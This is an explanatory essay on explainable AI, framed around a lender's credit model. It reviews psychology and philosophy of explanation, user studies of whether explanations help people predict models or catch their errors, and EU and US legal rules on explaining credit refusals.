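In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what caused their choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have mattered.

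Another experiment they discussed, published by Norman Maier in 1931, closely resembles the hint tests for language models. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and most who solved the puzzle did so within a minute of this hint. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned it.

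Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their behaviour largely by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would. In a study where participants assessed a job applicant, their reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had only read a description of the situation. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from a different language model improved predictions of a model's behaviour about nine tenths as much as the model's own explanations did.

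Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's reasons more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% counting those where they later said they had suspected something. In the other trials, they showed what the researchers called choice blindness and defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing details that only the rejected face had.

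People can defend choices they didn't make, even on important matters. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall and colleagues secretly altered voters' answers to a survey about policy. Voters caught no more than 22% of the altered answers, and many gave arguments for the opposite of what they had originally said.

Researchers designed these experiments to expose mistaken explanations, so they don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. A loan officer who applies a written policy may well report the real reason for a refusal. But the results weaken Zerilli's comparison, because a machine's explanations could be as accurate as people's and still be wrong much of the time.

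They also don't justify accepting unchecked explanations from machines. Courts and employers can compare a decision-maker's stated reasons with the written record and with earlier decisions, and people can appeal. A lender can check a model even more thoroughly by changing one fact in an application and running it again. The same test would be much less informative with a loan officer, who would remember the first application. Human confabulation is therefore a reason to distrust both kinds of explanation.

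### Can a false explanation give understanding?

Physicists often explain the pressure of a gas by pretending that its molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but the resulting law works well for thin gases, and physicists know that it fails when a gas is dense or close to turning liquid. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

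In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that post-hoc explanations can work like scientific models, which misrepresent their subjects but can still help people understand them. He is responding to the objection that a surrogate offers a mere rationalisation because it operates differently from the model it explains.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, adds a condition called bounded factivity, under which an explanation can be approximate if people state its limits and test what follows from it. Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which researchers trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Most theories of the disease focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers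 then measured the distance between these cells and the hormone-producing clusters and found it was shorter in people with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

To use an idealisation safely, people need to know where it fails. The surrogate rule about long-standing customers fails only for newcomers with a high income and low debt. Once the staff add that exception, they have the full rule and no longer need the approximation. In a large model, nobody can list all the exceptions, but staff can report which applicants they tested and how often the explanation failed. Physicists know when the gas law fails, but most users of LIME or SHAP have no comparable knowledge about their explanations. Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet.

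Oh also asks why we should accept a readable model, which simplifies the world, but not a post-hoc explanation, which simplifies another model. The comparison misses a difference that matters to someone affected by a decision. If the lender uses the points card, the card may predict repayment poorly, but it is still exactly why the applicant was refused. A surrogate can also be wrong about the reason for the refusal.

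### From the model to the world

Oh later identified a limit to what such explanations can establish. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain of two links:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

An after-the-fact explanation approximates a model, which itself approximates a real phenomenon. Researchers check the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and the explanation by measuring how faithful it is to the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin argue that this would be true even if the model predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful.

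Suppose unstable work causes people both to run up debts and to miss payments. A model could predict defaults very accurately from debt alone, and a faithful explanation would be that it relied on debt. If a relative paid off an applicant's debt, the model would approve the loan, as the explanation implies. But the applicant's work would be no more stable, so their ability to repay would not improve.

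The argument seems right and is compatible with Oh's earlier defence. Explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but those hypotheses need support from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment. In the diabetes study, the follow-up measurements supported a link with fat cells but didn't show that fat cells contribute to the disease.

Many researchers skip this extra step. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, such as which phone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

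Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew the effect of every feature. Even when the true relationships were linear and the model predicted well, SHAP and LIME scores typically didn't match the true effects, and often had the wrong sign. The mismatch grew with the number of features.

For SHAP, part of the reason is that each score depends on how the applicant differs from the average. Suppose a credit score falls by 2 points for every £1,000 of debt, and the average debt is £10,000. If features are independent, SHAP multiplies the effect by the applicant's difference from the average. Someone who owes £8,000 gets a SHAP score of −2 × (8 − 10) = +4, and someone who owes £13,000 gets −2 × (13 − 10) = −6. Both SHAP scores are correct, but a researcher who reads the +4 as "debt raises credit scores" would be wrong. Dividing each SHAP score by the difference from the average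 recovers the true effect of −2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps but doesn't solve the problem for realistic models, and they advise using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about data, not to confirm them.

### Testing instead of explaining

Afroogh and colleagues propose giving up on post-hoc explanations as a basis for public trust. Expert panels would instead test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify the system for particular uses, and keep records of its performance. Patients rely on medicines in this way without understanding how the drugs work. Developers would still study the insides of models to find and fix faults.

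One of their arguments for this change is that explaining a black box with a simpler model leads to an infinite regress. If the simpler model is incomplete, they say, a third model has to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This doesn't follow, because the lender's staff can find where the simpler model fails without a third model, by running the first two on the same applicants.

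The errors that explanation methods make are a better argument for the proposal by Afroogh and colleagues, but the proposal has drawbacks of its own. They acknowledge that experts bring the biases of their disciplines, that reviews could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could gain control of the panels. People without access to certified experts could also be at a disadvantage.

Testing has technical limits too. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a failed test can prove that a system lacks a property, but passing any finite number of tests can't prove that it will never fail. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases. Since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05, the testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand. That could still mean nearly 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and the estimate holds only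 while new cases resemble the test cases. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proved that a reliable model and a compromised one can get identical results on every measure based on predictions, including accuracy and how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The two models may still behave very differently in use. For example, a lender's model could pass every test but refuse everyone from a town where the lender has not yet opened a branch.

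The theorem shows that certifiers need evidence about how a model works, but not that current explanation methods provide it. Heat maps were poor at distinguishing networks that relied on a planted cue from those that did not. *Explainable AI* (2026) recommends certifying systems by both performance and explanation, which makes sense if certifiers also test the explanations.

Refused applicants want to know why the model refused them and what they could change. Even perfect testing would not reveal this, though a certificate might show that the model is right about 95% of applicants.

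### Disputed facts and different purposes

Each of these positions relies on a factual claim, and each is concerned with a different use of explanations.

| Position | Main purpose | Factual claim it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin: use a readable model | Finding and contesting errors in important decisions | An equally accurate readable model usually exists |
| Zerilli: give reasons that track behaviour | Judging whether a decision was justified | Short explanations can predict what the model does |
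| Oh: use approximations with stated limits | Learning about the world | People can find the limits and test the hypotheses |
| Afroogh and colleagues: test and certify | Deciding whether to rely on a system | Tests cover the conditions in which people will use it |

Evidence can settle the factual claims, often one system at a time. The lender can test whether Rudin's claim holds for its own data by training several readable models and comparing their accuracy with the network's. If one is just as accurate, the lender has little reason to keep the network and rely on approximate explanations of it.

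If the network is clearly better, the lender has to decide what it owes the people it refuses. Suppose the points card would wrongly refuse 300 more people a year than the network. Two people could agree on every fact about both models and still disagree about which to use. Someone who thinks every applicant is entitled to the exact grounds for a refusal might still choose the card, while someone who cares most about the 300 would choose the network and accept approximate explanations.

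## Which explanations help people judge a model's decisions?

If the lender keeps its network, its loan officers will have to work with approximate explanations. An explanation might help an officer predict the model's decisions on other applicants, notice the model's mistakes, or use its advice to make better decisions. Researchers have tested all three uses with people, and an explanation that helps with one often doesn't help with the others.

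### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early benchmark with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive, or whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, students saw a case with the network's answer and predicted how the network would answer an edited version. They did this with and without an explanation of the original answer. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

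The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the answer) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
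| Step-by-step edits that reverse the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. Every student first made the predictions without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. But the samples were small enough that real benefits could have gone undetected.

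The students couldn't tell which explanations helped them. They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, but those explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

One Anchor explanation gave students no help with an edited review because its rule no longer applied. The network had judged the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", to be positive, and the explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the network judged it negative.

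Language models' self-explanations have been little more helpful to human readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

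Some volunteers switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in an explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to predict incorrectly how the model would answer a question about police officers.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may come from the models guessing more often, since they could also answer that the information was insufficient. Still, the gap between the models and the volunteers is a reason for caution about studies that use models as the predictors to measure simulatability. On the questions both groups answered, the model judge and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

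In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heat maps helped people predict an image classifier's output, but their predictions were still only 60.7% accurate. On images that the classifier got wrong, people predicted its output correctly less than half the time.

### When a readable formula hides a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people would do better if they could see the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people saw either its complete formula or only its predictions. Otherwise, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

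In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. But understanding the simple model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they strayed from its predictions as much as people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although the model was more accurate than they were.

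The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the odd layout, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Unfaithfulness can't be the cause, because the formula was a perfectly faithful explanation.

The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The lender could similarly flag unusual applicants. It could also ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction, since people who priced the apartments first were better at correcting the transparent model than people in the earlier experiments, though a comparison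 between experiments is weaker evidence.

### Finding errors in written reasoning

Officers who read a language model's reasoning have to notice its flaws, including what it leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one picture and scenario each, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the model's reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning.

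| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people didn't notice when a step was missing from the reasoning, and omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that models produced without interference. This is a serious weakness for lending, where the missing step could be the influence of an applicant's sex. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording such as "it is evident that" lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39%, but it had no clear effect on how much they said they trusted the system.

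People's trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). An officer who already thinks an applicant is a bad risk may therefore read the reasons for a refusal less critically. But a correlation can't show which came first, and people may also have rejected a verdict because they had found an error.

The layout of the reasoning matters too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people solutions in six formats and asked them to find planted errors. These are the results for four of the formats:

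| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. A plan may make a solution look organised while drawing attention away from the step that fails. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so every percentage is based on a few dozen answers at most. The difference between 95.5% and 57.1% is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in false alarms probably reflects the answers of about three people.

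### Following advice when it is wrong

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell the two apart and act accordingly. A study can miss this difference if it reports only how accurate people's decisions were. Suppose a share q of the model's advice is right, and people accept right advice with probability R and wrong advice with probability W. Then

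accuracy = qR + (1 − q)(1 − W)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept its answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. People's accuracy rises by 8 points because they follow the model more often, even though they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

The best-known evidence of this effect is a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which had more than 1,500 participants according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

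*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a similar result. People in the experiment received either one overall recommendation or separate advice based on each type of data, with or without explanations in words. Appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) was 61.8% with the overall recommendation alone and 66.9% with separate advice and explanations. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures suggest that the AI was right about three quarters of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored higher than every group.

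Following a model's answers more often is dangerous where the model is usually wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate on the questions it got right, but didn't meaningfully help on the rest.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The last column below, R − W, measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

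| What people saw | Accepted right answers (R) | Accepted wrong answers (W) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't really support this. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points. The two-sided version's advantage on wrong answers was about seven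 points, which could also be chance with groups of 25.

Presenting arguments on both sides is still promising because it gives people something to check. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. In that study, explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers.

### Pixels, concepts and layers of detail

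None of these experiments explained the same decisions to people at all four levels (input features, concepts, internal mechanisms and verbal reasons). Few studies compare levels directly, and those that do are narrow. Lim and colleagues found few controlled studies even of different layouts for written reasoning.

In the clearest comparison, people judged a network's decisions more accurately from scores for concepts than from heat maps of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used photographs with captions, such as a taxi with the word "cab" printed below it. People looked at heat maps and judged whether the network relied more on the object or on the caption. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), people were almost always right when they saw scores for the two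 concepts instead.

The difference is huge, but the test favours concepts because the researchers asked which of two concepts mattered more, which is what concept scores measure. An engineer who doesn't suspect the caption wouldn't think to request a score for it. Still, the result shows that people can't reliably work out the concept from highlighted pixels.

Other studies vary how much detail an explanation gives. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied explanations from a logic-based system that draws conclusions such as "this ship is fishing illegally". They simplified each explanation by removing repeated facts and trivial logical steps. Some versions also left out background knowledge, or the general rules that connected the facts, or both. The 111 members of the public whose ratings they analysed generally preferred the more detailed version of an explanation.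 But the complete version scored no better than the one that left out only repeated facts and trivial steps, and 65% of the people who compared these two saw no additional information in the complete version.

Five defence experts gave similar ratings. One found the definition of illegal fishing essential because, surprisingly, the offence doesn't have to involve fish. This suggests that experts' needs aren't just a matter of more or less detail, but five people are too few to establish a general difference. The study also measured satisfaction, which was a poor guide to usefulness in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

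There is little evidence on whether novices and experts need different levels of detail. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, recommends a moderate amount and reports some support for starting with an overview and adding detail later. It cites one study in which novices benefited less from explanations than experts but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Layered explanations only help people who look through them, and in *Better Together?* (2024), several novices who could choose among explanations with different levels of detail answered by intuition instead of searching for the information. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) recruited ten novices and ten experts to compare explanations shown one by one with explanations shown together, but set out to measure only usability and satisfaction.

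These experiments suggest that an explanation with the right content can fail because people overlook part of it. They don't test the philosophical case for a best level of abstraction, because that case is about which explanation fits the model's behaviour.

### Why a false explanation can be worse than none

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, who has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender, that their income is too low. The applicant takes a second job, applies again and is refused again. Without any explanation, they would have known that they didn't know the reason, and might have asked. Because of the false explanation, they work for months to fix the wrong problem and have no reason to look for the real one.

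It can mislead the loan officer as well. An officer who sees an unexplained refusal may check the file, while one who reads a sensible reason may think no check is needed. If the model relied on the applicant's sex, the sensible reason makes the officer, whose job is to catch such errors, less likely to catch this one. People have trouble telling from the text alone that an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

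An implausible explanation does less damage of this kind because people are more likely to question it. It can still do harm. Bove and colleagues note that a lack of faithfulness may also lead people to reject the system, which would be a loss if its decisions were good.

### A good explanation for whom?

Martens and colleagues conclude that a poor explanation can do more harm than an unexplained prediction. They also argue that an explanation is good only if it fits the recipient's mental model (their working picture of how something behaves). This fit depends on who the recipient is, what they want to do and the circumstances. An explanation can be meant to encourage people to adopt a system, justify a decision, reveal mistakes, improve the model or help people learn.

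A faithful explanation can therefore be a bad one. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when earning $200 more would have secured approval. They also imagine a loan officer who gets SHAP scores for 20 features, can't interpret them, and ignores a model that would have improved the lender's decisions. Each explanation might suit an engineer looking for faults. An explanation can also reveal too much, for instance by showing fraudsters which transactions a bank finds suspicious.

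"Fit" is a risky standard if it means agreement with what someone already believes. The officer in the example thinks that only income matters, so a false explanation about income would fit that belief. Martens and colleagues warn of this danger, describing a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's own views, even though the model doesn't. A better reading is that an explanation should connect with what people believe and correct it where it is wrong, which requires the explanation to be faithful to the model as well.

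The apartment experiments support the emphasis on purpose, because the two-feature formula was the best explanation for predicting the model's output but a poor one for catching its mistake. Martens and colleagues don't yet have a measure of fit, and they call for researchers to develop one. Until one exists, the lender can test explanations on the tasks people need them for. It could mix some known mistakes into the refusals that officers review, and count how many the officers catch with each kind of explanation and without one. It could also ask applicants what they would change before applying again, and run the model on the changed applications.

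## What do law and auditing demand of an explanation?

A lender must give the explanations the law requires, even if others would help people more. European and American rules mostly require explanations in terms of facts about the applicant, such as debt. They don't require an account of what individual neurons did, and they give the lender considerable freedom to choose which facts to name.

### Neither the formula nor every step

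The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The company sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

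The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In an Austrian case about a customer's score, a court-appointed expert thought this should include the customer's data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. In the expert's view, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

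The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should also understand how it used them. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

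The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. Nobody can contest ten billion steps of arithmetic, so the full trace doesn't qualify, even though it is the only explanation that is always faithful. The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are merely plausible. But the explanation the Court suggested requires only behavioural faithfulness. It would be the same for networks A and B, because they respond identically to every change in an applicant's data. It also avoids the conflict between simplicity and accuracy that Rao suspected in the AI Act.

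The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The Court did not require this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that the customer cannot.

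### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the person affected thinks the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

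Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help. The applicant could then learn whether the officer merely consulted the score or let it determine the decision, which no analysis of the network could reveal.

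Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that a system's developer must prepare for authorities. Mahale quotes two of the items: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Both items require a global explanation, whereas Article 86 requires a local one.

The Annex IV duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also lets smaller companies use a simplified form. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

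It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives it the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to this group until December 2027. For now, a refused applicant can more safely rely on the GDPR.

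Enforcement also differs. The AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for companies that give authorities misleading information in reply to a request. Its list of larger fines, up to €15 million or 3%, doesn't include Article 86, so the penalty for misleading an applicant under that article depends on national rules.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B, they must send refused applicants a notice of the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, this duty is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot a mistake in their records.

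The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So the notice names input features, usually in broad groups, without describing the mechanism.

The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons or the ban on treating people differently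 because of a protected characteristic. Accurate reasons may matter more without the effects test, because the basis for a lender's decision is now more important than the pattern of its decisions.

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it explains | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Person affected | How the system used their data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On paper, but unclear in practice |
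| AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities | The system's general logic | From December 2027 |
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | The main facts that counted against them | Yes |

### How one bank would choose the reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine one proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank that later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant could understand, such as several measures of credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default,

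s = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default, so a higher score is worse.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and applicants need to know what the standard was. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, but the example given for it uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark and the other with everyone who applied, so the law permits the first comparison but does not require it.

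The law leaves open how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the score by 4, but only if both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
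|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant needed a score 3.5 lower to qualify, correcting the figure for credit use would be enough on its own, but the applicant would have to fix both of the named problems to qualify that way. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

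Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither gets any weight in the ranking. The lender's own model treats a newcomer's low income and high debt this way, so the ranking would include only the lack of customer history.

The bank can also change the principal reason by combining factors, without changing the model or the reference profile. If it counted credit history and credit use as one factor, "credit record", that factor's share would be 4 and it would come first on the notice.

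### Debt or customer history?

The refused applicant has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender. Is the principal reason "debt too high" or "not a long-standing customer"?

The bank's method can give either answer, because Shapley values depend on the reference case the applicant is compared with. The method attributes the refusal to debt if the reference is an approved newcomer, and to customer history if it is a long-standing customer with the applicant's income and debt. Both references qualify for the loan and differ from the applicant in one respect, so asking for a close comparison doesn't determine which reason the bank gives.

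The official example method doesn't settle it either. It works with points, so take the lender's points card, on which customer history counts two points, high income and low debt count one each, and the pass mark is two. People who score exactly two are either newcomers with a high income and low debt, or long-standing customers with neither. If newcomers make up a share p of this group, the applicant falls short of the group's averages by

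debt: p

customer history: 2(1 − p)

Debt is the larger shortfall only if p is above two thirds, so an applicant could get a different principal reason because of who else applied.

The lender could also give ten points for customer history instead of two. Every decision would stay the same, but long-standing customers would score far above the pass mark. Only newcomers would score near it, and debt would be the only reason to report. So even a model that anyone can read leaves some choice about which reason to report.

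The lender would do best to name both debt and customer history. Either low debt or a long history would have secured the loan, and the rules don't limit this notice to one reason. Naming only debt would give the applicant something they could act on, but it wouldn't reveal that the lender favours existing customers. If the lender named only customer history, the applicant might not realise that paying off the debt would help. The lender could still leave out income, which didn't count against this applicant.

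### When the lender picks the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers looking for a fault, everyone wants an accurate explanation. But a lender that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge, even if another would be more useful to the applicant.

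Whoever provides the explanation can choose among many defensible ones without lying. Bordt and colleagues identify four sources of this freedom: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone shifted almost all the importance assigned to one feature onto another.

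The lender can also influence explanations in a subtler way, through its choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On the credit data, even when two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for the other. A lender could try several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and an examiner would struggle to show that the choice was improper.

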